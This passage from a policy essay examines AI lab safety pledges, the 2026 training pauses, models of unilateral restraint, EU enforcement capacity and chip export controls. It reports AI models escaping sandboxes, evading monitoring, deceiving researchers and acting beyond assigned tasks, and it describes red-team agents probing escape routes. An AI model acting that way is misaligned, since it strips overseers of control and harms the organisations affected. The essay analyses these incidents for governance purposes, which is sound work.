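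Anthropic's change matters most because its pledge had been the clearest. The blog post *I read every major AI lab's safety plan* quotes an earlier version of Anthropic's policy, which made a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

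The case for this condition is that if Anthropic stops while an equally capable rival continues, the rival will build the dangerous model anyway, and Anthropic will lose the position from which it hopes to influence the industry. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that the leaders of the largest labs, including Amodei, have since said publicly that none of them can slow down alone.

A footnote in the old policy already contained a similar exception, which let Anthropic set its safeguards aside if it believed that a competitor was about to pass a dangerous threshold without adequate ones. The rewritten policy turned this exception into the general rule, so Anthropic now has to stop only if it has a lead over its competitors.

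Anthropic at least changed its rule in public instead of breaking it in secret, and companies should revise these documents as they learn more. But a pledge to pause is useful mainly when a company would lose a lot by pausing, which is also when it has the most reason to revise the pledge.

Companies have also weakened their promises about military use. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military applications and gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026. Yet Anthropic also provided the best example so far of a lab keeping to a limit at real cost. It refused to allow the Pentagon unrestricted use of its model, because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract.

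That refusal limited what one customer could do but didn't slow any development. Such limits are also hard to check. When journalists asked Amodei about Anthropic's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he didn't know how the military had used the system. He maintained that the use didn't cross the company's red lines, because a human had made the final decision.

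### What the labs stopped in 2026

The pauses of 2026 are the main evidence that labs will hold themselves back. Several affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and software rewards it for doing well.

| Case | What stopped | How long | Known cost | What customers could use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release; its largest planned run | Two weeks; the largest run until 28 August | Research delays; extra computing for monitoring | OpenAI's existing models |
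| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days | Computing for security tests; training without internet access afterwards | GPT-6 Astra, and two more GPT-6 models launched at about the same time |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | A release planned for October | OpenAI released a successor on 17 November | A few weeks without an upgrade to sell | The existing GPT-6 models |
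| Anthropic, November | The main training of its next model | At least six weeks | Dozens of technical staff moved to safety and related work, and more than 100 others moving | Anthropic's existing models |

The August case is the closest to a safety framework working as intended. On 7 August OpenAI decided that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards at that level even during development. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company kept a significant number of Astra jobs paused until they met a stricter security standard.

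OpenAI writes that the work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It gives no total figure, but estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. The monitoring should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something suspicious. If staff can't conclusively rule out a serious breach within another 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On 27 June, by contrast, staff who responded to an alert let the evaluation continue.

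The pause was only partial. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted its largest run on 28 August. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September, less than a month after the warning about the model's hacking ability.

OpenAI paused frontier model training in September after a research model exploited a configuration error and reached an outside chatbot. It resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found flaws in almost every service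 with a limited internet connection. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without internet access, which is a more lasting restriction than the 11-day pause.

Customers would hardly have noticed the pause in training. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna at about the same time, in the week before 29 September, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). The public also couldn't tell when the pause ended, because OpenAI didn't announce the restart until 23 October, when training had already been running again for twice as long as it had been paused.

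There was also little outside confirmation. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier that year. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organizations that it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

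OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra at the end of September. Gangwar cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and had gone beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI described the problem more mildly, saying the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

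OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. The earlier model had been due sometime in October, so customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer than planned for an upgrade. OpenAI claimed that the new version beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work, at a fraction of the cost. OpenAI doesn't seem to have fallen behind its competitors by holding back a release it thought unsafe.

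In these cases OpenAI was also fixing faults that could have hurt its own business. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any of those organisations might complain or sue. A company that cared only about profit might also have paused for 11 days. The episodes are good evidence that a lab will pause to fix a known fault, but weaker evidence that it would pause for a danger that falls mostly on other people.

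OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published the day after the GPT-6.2 release, presents the pauses and the shelved model as part of a policy of pacing the company's work. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI writes that its decisions "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a committee of its foundation's board. This wording leaves the company the same kind of discretion that Stelling and colleagues found in the frameworks. The Future of Life Institute had recommended that OpenAI prevent its leaders from overruling the Safety Advisory Group.

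Anthropic's delay is a harder test because Anthropic announced it 13 days after its main rival released a stronger model. But the delay affects an early stage of training, so it may take months to affect what Anthropic can sell.

### What one lab's restraint achieves

Even a lab that keeps its promise may not achieve much by itself. Gan models three labs, one of which cuts the share of its compute that goes to capability research while the other two respond in their own interest. Without any restraint, each lab in the model devotes 50% of its compute to that research, and the risk of catastrophe is 75%.

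| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if one lab slows | Risk if all three keep to the same limit | Share of the possible reduction that one lab achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

Most of the improvement comes from the restrained lab's own models. If its rivals stayed at 50%, the risk in the first row would be about 61% under Gan's formula. The rivals' response lowers it by only about four more points.

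That response depends on two opposing effects. When one lab slows down, each remaining lab is more likely to win the prize for commercial leadership, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe and more reason to be careful. But the contest also becomes more like a two-lab race, in which each month of lead changes the odds more, and this gives labs a reason to speed up. For a small slowdown by one lab, the first effect is stronger only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times the basic value that each lab keeps whoever wins, where N is the number of labs. With three labs this threshold is 3, exactly the ratio Gan assumes, so rivals don't react to a small slowdown. With four labs the threshold is 8, so at the same ratio the others would want to speed up.

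Under Gan's formulas, a large cut would badly hurt the lab that made it. If the lab cut its spending to 0.06% while its rivals spent 35%, it would finish about four years after them, and its chance of winning the prize would fall from one in three to about 1%. Its expected payoff would drop by about a fifth, even counting the lower risk of catastrophe.

Short pauses reduce a lab's chance of winning the prize far less. Finishing 11 days later would lower it from 33.3% to 32.7%, and finishing six weeks later would lower it to about 31%. By this measure, every pause in 2026 was a much smaller sacrifice than a common rule would require of each lab.

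In Gan's model, each lab picks one research share and sticks to it, so it can't see a rival hold back and then do the same, as firms can in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Gan's model also leaves out the benefit Amodei hopes for, that other companies will adopt a careful lab's safety methods. Both omissions probably make restraint look less useful than it is. But Amodei's hope depends on rivals choosing to copy safety work, and they could do that whether or not the careful lab slowed down.

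The White House Accord wouldn't change the incentive to race in this model, because it leaves each lab free to choose its speed. The audits could still lower the risk by making safety research more productive. A 25% increase in productivity would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if the labs kept the same pace. But the labs would then speed up, raising their research share from 50% to 61%, and the risk would end up at 66%. The extra speed would cancel about a quarter of the reduction. Gan leaves out how well auditors would catch a dangerous model before it did harm, which is a large part of what audits are for.

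### How long a lead lasts

A leading company that pauses alone uses up some of its lead. In 2025 Greenblatt estimated that lead at two to nine months. OpenAI's two training pauses add up to 25 days, so a company with even a two-month lead could have taken both and stayed ahead.

The gap between OpenAI and Anthropic may be much smaller. OpenAI's claim to have beaten Fable rests on one test, but it suggests that the two companies are close. Two companies can't both have a significant lead over each other, so if both adopted Anthropic's new condition, at most one would have to pause. In a close race, neither would have to, even though that is when each has the most reason to cut corners.

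The American lead over China is also short, about six months by Scher and colleagues' estimate. Chinese labs publish the weights of many of their strongest models, so open models probably trail closed ones by roughly six months too. If a lab paused for longer than that, people could soon run open models about as capable as the one it was holding back.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, made this point when the company explained its August pause. He spoke of an urgent need to prepare for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On this view, a lead is most useful for building defences before others catch up, and a lab wastes its lead if it does nothing until they do. A pause is easier to justify if staff use it to work on safety and share what they learn.

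### "We will if they will"

A company that can't stop alone could promise to stop once others do. Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute objects that these offers take effect only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, all stop at once on identical and verifiable terms. The offers don't commit the companies to anything, because none of them says what would start or end a pause, or who would judge whether the conditions had been met.

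A more useful promise would name a smaller group and a specific action. For example, a lab might promise not to start any training run above a certain size for 60 days. The 60 days would begin once two of its four closest competitors had made the same promise and an outside evaluator had confirmed that they had stopped.

In the three-lab example, a lab loses $7bn by taking the precaution alone but gains $4bn if all three take it. Companies might therefore sign a promise to act only if the others do, since that removes the risk of acting alone.

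The agreement doesn't remove the temptation to cheat. A lab that secretly skipped the precaution while the others paid for it would gain $11bn instead of $4bn. Suppose the labs face this choice every year, and the agreement collapses once cheating is discovered. If the others discover it after one year, the cheat makes $11bn in total, and a lab that keeps its word does better after three years, with $12bn. If they take two years, the cheat makes $22bn, and keeping its word earns a lab more only if the agreement would have lasted at least six years. So quick detection matters as much as the wording of the promise.

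Some promises are much easier to check than others. Anyone can see whether a company has released a model. To confirm a pause in training, an evaluator would need records of the jobs running on all the company's computers, including rented ones. To check a limit on the share of compute used for research, the evaluator would also need a definition of research, since the company could relabel some of it as customer service. If the company promised not to use a new model to help build the next one, the evaluator would need to see how staff use it.

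Embedded evaluators could provide much of the assurance a company needs that its rivals have also stopped. If the same evaluator worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, it could tell each company that the other had stopped, without revealing how either trains its models. The arrangement would be much weaker without Google, Meta and xAI.

Antitrust law is another obstacle because it restricts agreements between competitors, and customers could argue that a deal to improve products more slowly harms them. A lab that slows down on its own avoids this problem, but a promise that takes effect when rivals match it looks much more like an agreement.

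Gan points to Justice Department guidance that puts some joint research and standard-setting under the rule of reason, meaning officials weigh an arrangement's benefits against its harm to competition instead of condemning it automatically. He thinks the law could distinguish limits on the pace of research from agreements on prices or output. But his model has no prices, so he can't use it to show that customers wouldn't be worse off. A shared standard for testing models would probably be easier to defend than a shared limit on research, though it would do less to slow the race.

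### What would settle the question

To show convincingly that it keeps such promises, a company would have to pause as promised, for long enough to threaten its competitive position, while rivals released better models. Outside evaluators would have to confirm what it had stopped and that it had met its own conditions before restarting. Rosenbacke and colleagues regard a power to stop as only a claim until someone has used or tested it under independent observation. A lab could test its own with little effort by letting an evaluator pick a training run without warning and time how long staff take to halt it.

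Anthropic's delay could help test whether companies keep their safety promises. METR's team is in a position to report whether Anthropic has really held off on its main training, and what its researchers and computers are doing in the meantime. If Anthropic keeps waiting while OpenAI pulls ahead, people who trust developers will have much better evidence than they have now, but if it starts early because a rival has released something stronger, the evidence will favor its critics. Whether one lab can slow the others depends on what OpenAI does in those weeks. An evaluator inside OpenAI could check whether it moves any compute out of capability research.

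## Can governments do the job, and will they?

Anyone who wants to compel developers, make them liable or bind them by treaty needs governments that are able and willing to act. An able government has the staff, access to models and legal powers to find a problem and make someone fix it. A willing one will use them even if that costs it export sales or annoys an ally. More money can help an agency that lacks staff, but it won't help much if the agency's superiors don't want it to act.

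### Four kinds of supervisor

Some of the bodies that supervise frontier AI can give orders, and others can only test and advise.

| Body | How it learns about models | What it can impose |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office, part of the European Commission | Can demand documents and access to models | Extra safeguards; restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model in the EU; fines |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department | Tests models by agreement with developers | Nothing |
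| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Tests models by agreement with developers | Nothing |
| State bodies in California and, from January 2027, New York | Receive developers' reports | Penalties, through lawsuits by the attorney general |

Voluntary testing can still find faults that a developer has missed. In September 2025 OpenAI said that CAISI had found two new security flaws in its ChatGPT agent, which the company then fixed. But if CAISI found a danger that was expensive to fix and mostly threatened people outside the company, it could only ask the developer to fix it.

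The AI Office has much stronger powers but few people to use them. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* reports that it has about 145 staff, of whom roughly 35 supervise the most capable models, and that the work will probably need more than 150. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives almost the same number for the supervisory team. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) describes 38 additional staff. These may be largely the same people, because *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the New York Times still counted only about 40 people in the safety unit in late September.

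If 36 people split their time equally among the nine companies that the Future of Life Institute graded, each company would get the equivalent of four people, fewer than the six that METR alone has inside Anthropic.

Hiring is slow because the EU's pay scales can't match what AI companies offer. The unit also had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*. Its current head has a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience in AI safety. The Commission is trying to make up for some of this, and has appointed a lead scientific adviser for model testing. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is also building its own secure environments for testing models.

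For now the AI Office depends heavily on what others tell it. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in November that companies had reported incidents to the office but that it still lacked an overall picture. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that developers sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, and that Brussels learned of some cases from the press. Hiring more people would not be enough. Anthropic found its incidents by searching transcripts that only it held, so the office would also need access to such records and would have to search them.

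### What the EU has done with its powers

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and used them within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August.

Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of questions the Commission sent. One went to developers of advanced models and covered security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data, and was about copyright. The large number of companies contacted is therefore weak evidence of a large effort on safety.

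On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions. It asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

These are sensible questions, but they came almost four months after the attack on Hugging Face. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reported that by mid-October the Commission had neither found a breach of the Act nor imposed a penalty. In November Virkkunen still described a formal investigation as a possible next step. By then OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra and was about to release its successor.

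There is also a dispute about whether the Act covers the 2026 incidents. It generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the incidents began in tests. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the Act doesn't apply during testing but does apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Some lawyers disagree. Even if the official is right, the AI Office could act only after the escape and would have had no power over the careless test that allowed it.

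Europe's willingness to regulate AI is also uncertain. Dagens PS quotes Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament, who fears that the Trump administration will treat enforcement as an attack on American commercial interests. Uuk's October newsletter cites New York Times reporting that the Commission had not decided whether to regulate more strictly, partly because of the economic cost if other countries don't follow. Axel Voss, a German member of the Parliament and an ally of the Commission's president, complained publicly that enforcement of the Act was too weak.

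On the other hand, the Commission fined Google €890m in July for breaking its law on digital markets, so it will sometimes penalise a large American company despite the risk of retaliation. By then it had years of experience with competition cases, but the AI Office is still working out what evidence it needs. I think that explains at least part of the office's caution.

### Investigations and lawsuits elsewhere

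American states have been quicker to move from questions to lawsuits, though they are using older laws. On 14 October eight attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety, and Texas followed on 23 October, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). No court has decided these cases. They rest on consumer protection law, so they don't test whether California can enforce the duties in SB 53.

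Penalties under the older laws can also be far larger. On 21 October a court in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $25bn for deceptive statements about privacy and other practices. That is 25,000 times the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53. Meta will appeal. If the penalty stands, a developer may risk a larger penalty for making a false statement about safety than for failing to report an incident.

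An official at the US Federal Trade Commission confirmed on 30 September that the agency is investigating AI labs. Australia is investigating a breach of Medicare, its public health insurance scheme. On 16 October three American agencies, including the standards institute that houses CAISI, published ten voluntary practices for handling an AI agent that takes significant actions nobody told it to take.

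### Chip controls as a test of the United States

Chip export controls are a better test of the American government, because it has controlled exports of Nvidia's best chips since August 2022. The rules are compulsory, and the chips have to be physically shipped. If officials struggle to enforce these controls, they will probably find it even harder to supervise what happens inside a lab's computers.

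#### The sales that Washington approved

In December 2025 the administration agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200 chips, with the government taking 25% of the revenue, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. CoinGape's *California Joins SEC in Investigating Nvidia Over China Chip Diversion Risks* reports that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, out of about 3.4 million that companies had requested.

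Tencent got permission to buy 150,000 of these chips and Alibaba half that number. The Pentagon now lists both firms as Chinese military companies. Lau and colleagues report that none of the approved chips had shipped by May, and that Nvidia says it has since stopped sending H200s to China. The approvals therefore show what the government was prepared to allow, which may be much more than China received.

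The administration chose to permit these chip sales, so they were not a failure to catch smugglers. Its argument was that a complete ban would give the Chinese chip maker Huawei a protected home market. Someone who accepts that argument can see the approvals as reasonable policy, but they are a bad sign for any safety plan that depends on Washington consistently denying chips to China.

#### The Megaspeed case

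Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, was a major Nvidia customer. American investigators suspect it of passing restricted chips to Chinese companies, which it denies. Most of the dates below come from the government's account, as reported in MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce opens an investigation |
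| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for its sales records |
| June 2025 | American and Singaporean officials inspect a site; Nvidia stops selling to Megaspeed |
| Late 2025 | The Justice Department takes over |
| 23 November 2026 | Commerce puts Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List, which restricts exports to them |

The government was clearly able to investigate, going from requesting records to inspecting a site abroad in about a month. But it then took another 17 months to formally restrict the company.

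The delay may have an innocent explanation, since Nvidia had already stopped selling to Megaspeed and prosecutors may want time to build a criminal case. The New York Times, relying on unnamed officials, gave a less innocent account in which Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators in August 2025 and cited permission from a senior Commerce official. Commerce says it acted "strictly by the book". Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) notes that no charges are public, so outsiders can't yet tell which account is right.

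Investigators have had more success elsewhere. The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026) describes a suspected smuggling ring in Texas that allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fake company. In another case, prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle servers worth billions of dollars. These cases show that officials can catch smugglers, but not what share they catch. According to a congressman who was present, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded in closed testimony on 1 December that some chips had ended up in China. Huang maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the law.

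#### The data centres next door

A Chinese company that could rent chips abroad didn't need to smuggle them. Chinese technology companies lease about 65% of data-centre capacity in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. Senator Maria Cantwell cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models on advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, and accused the US Commerce Department of continuing to allow this despite warnings.

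The interim rule of 16 November begins to close this gap. Suppliers need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. Data centres must also identify who is using the chips.

The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 Nvidia H100s. At the speed assumed earlier for the MIRI draft's 16 chips, a cluster of that size could train a model like DeepSeek-R1 in about four months. It would need about eight years to reach the 10²⁶ operations at which the FRONTIER Act would apply. The threshold is therefore low enough to make frontier training impractical on a single cluster of that size. A customer could still try to split its work among several suppliers that don't know about one another.

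The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed Commerce to issue it. It appeared 18 days after the New York Times reported that American intelligence officials considered a former Megaspeed executive, who was close to Huang, to be a Chinese intelligence asset. The attorney general says investigators have reached no conclusion about that. After years of doing neither, officials restricted overseas rentals and listed Megaspeed within 25 days of the story. They are unlikely to have become much more capable in a month, so they probably became more willing to act.

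This matters for the FRONTIER Act, which would let only the Secretary of Commerce stop a dangerous model. House Democrats have just begun investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with the family of the current Secretary, Howard Lutnick, influenced his decisions on chips. Even with a Secretary under no suspicion, a law would be safer if a second official could also start the process, or if the Secretary had to explain in writing why a referred danger didn't justify an order.

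#### What Congress put in the defence bill

Congress now wants to take some of these choices away from the administration. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reported on 4 December that congressional leaders had agreed to add three measures to the annual defence bill:

- The **AI Overwatch Act** would block sales of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months, and restrict remote access to them.
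- The **Chip Security Act** would direct Commerce to require a way of tracking advanced chips sent abroad.
- The **Match Act** would further restrict sales of chip-making equipment, after a period of negotiation with allies.

Congress hadn't yet passed the annual bill, but it has done so every year for half a century. The measures had just got through the stage at which the White House usually lobbies for changes.

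Nvidia and other companies had said that tracking chips was untested and might not be feasible. But on 30 November, the day before Huang testified, Nvidia announced location checks, based on its own tracking software, for some overseas cloud providers. Governments should perhaps be a little sceptical when a company says a check is technically impossible.

### What political money buys

The same episode gives some idea of how much influence a company can buy. In 2025 Nvidia led a campaign, with White House support, to remove the Gain AI Act from that year's defence bill. The Act would have given American companies the first chance to buy advanced chips. Its sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, says Nvidia spent $5m and hired dozens of lobbyists to stop it. Representative Gregory Meeks has also pointed to a reported $25m gift from Nvidia towards the White House ballroom, which he says came months before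 the H200 approval. The timing doesn't prove that the gift affected the decision.

These sums are tiny compared with the sales at stake. Nvidia made $2.4bn from less advanced chips in China and the surrounding region in the three months to October 2026, or about $26m a day. Spending $30m would pay for itself if it protected even a few days of such sales, while supporters of stricter controls have no comparable sales to protect.

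But the lobbying achieved less in 2026. Nvidia had kept the Gain AI Act out of the 2025 bill, but a year later it couldn't keep out Banks's new proposal, the AI Overwatch Act. Lobbying seems to work best when few voters are paying attention, and by December national television was covering the Nvidia affair.

Companies and investors also pay for election campaigns. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100m to support candidates who favour light regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20m gift to Public First Action, which supports stronger rules. Candidates who want strict rules still won in November, including Scott Wiener and Abdul El-Sayed. But a fund like Leading the Future could succeed without defeating them if other politicians avoid the subject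 for fear of becoming its next target.

### What a Democratic Congress can do

Democrats will control both chambers from January, but they will be well short of the votes to override a veto. Most bills also need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, so the 56 Democrats will need four Republicans to join them. They still have several ways to act.

Republicans and Democrats can negotiate. On 3 December Trump signed a bipartisan law that speeds up permits for energy projects and requires new data centres to pay for the extra electricity they use. *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects* (Neenan, 2026) describes it as one of the rare cases in which he chose to work with Democrats. The law gave the administration faster construction and voters some protection from higher bills. A safety law would need a similar exchange. It could combine compulsory audits with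 the national standard that industry wants, though Trahan's plan to preserve stricter state laws would leave Democrats with less to offer.

They can also attach measures to a bill that the president doesn't want to veto, as with the chip controls. This suits short provisions with broad support. The whole FRONTIER Act would be harder to attach because it has many sections that someone might oppose.

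Finally, members of Congress can investigate without the president's signature. Committees can demand documents and make executives testify under oath. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican chair released the chip licensing records in November, so investigations can work even when one party controls both Congress and the White House. But those records covered approvals only up to May, and an inquiry that reveals a decision six months later can embarrass officials but can't stop a training run.

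Democrats may also get in one another's way. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special panel on AI, to protect their own committees' authority. If five committees each question OpenAI about a different part of the same incident, perhaps none will understand the whole incident.

Liability also attracts some bipartisan interest. Crowell & Moring describes a bill by Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, that would let people sue over hacking by AI agents. The bill could be easier to pass than one creating a regulator, because it needs no new agency.

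### Whether other regulators began this way

Supporters of regulation can reply that every agency starts out weak. The first American food and drug law, passed in 1906, let officials act against mislabelled medicines but didn't require companies to show that a medicine was safe. In 1937 a liquid antibiotic containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. Officials could seize it only because its maker had mislabelled it as an "elixir", a name for medicines that contain alcohol. Congress required evidence of safety in 1938 and evidence of effectiveness in 1962.

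Aviation followed a similar path. The federal government began licensing pilots and aircraft in 1926. It created what is now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in 1958, two years after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon and killed 128 people.

Given this history, having only 36 officials in Brussels doesn't prove that regulation can't work. The history also suggests that the Nvidia affair was fairly typical, because governments often tighten rules after a scandal. But the comparison is less reassuring in other ways.

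Governments may act too slowly. Evidence that drugs were safe became compulsory only 32 years after the first drug law. The EU got its first powers to enforce a law two years after that law came into force, and Amodei worries about what swarms of agents could do within 6 to 12 months.

Drug and aviation regulators learned from accidents that killed dozens or hundreds of people, and AI regulators can learn in the same way from incidents such as the one at Hugging Face. But if a catastrophe comes before enough of these smaller incidents, there may be no chance to correct the rules afterwards.

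A drug company can't sell a drug, or make money from it, until a regulator approves it. This gives the regulator power even when the company knows more about the drug. The EU has some of the same power over AI companies because it controls access to its market, but it has much less power over a model that a lab uses only internally.

An AI regulator with plenty of staff could still have trouble proving its case, because scientists haven't agreed on how to test for loss of control. Drug regulators, by contrast, can ask for a clinical trial, and most scientists agree on how to run one.

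Even a mature regulator can depend too much on the company it supervises. The FAA had delegated much of the certification of the 737 Max to Boeing's own employees before two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. AI regulators start with a larger knowledge gap between them and the companies they supervise, and will be tempted to delegate even more.

### Evidence to look for in 2027

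The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had, and it could test its own ability to detect incidents by checking their answers against a sample of the companies' logs. If its staff found an incident that neither company had reported, that would be the best evidence so far that a public body can detect what a developer has missed. Finding none would mean little unless the staff had enough access to spot one. To test this, a lab could hide a harmless staged incident in its records and see whether the staff find it.

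Governments' willingness to act is easier to observe than their ability, because it shows when they have something to lose by acting. In Europe, a good test would be whether the Commission restricts a popular American model while Washington is threatening retaliation. In the United States, it would be whether Commerce refuses a large chip sale that the president favours, or whether Congress passes a safety law when no scandal is in the news. The Megaspeed case could provide evidence of both ability and willingness. If prosecutors bring charges, the court records may show when officials knew enough to act, and therefore how much of the 17 months they needed.
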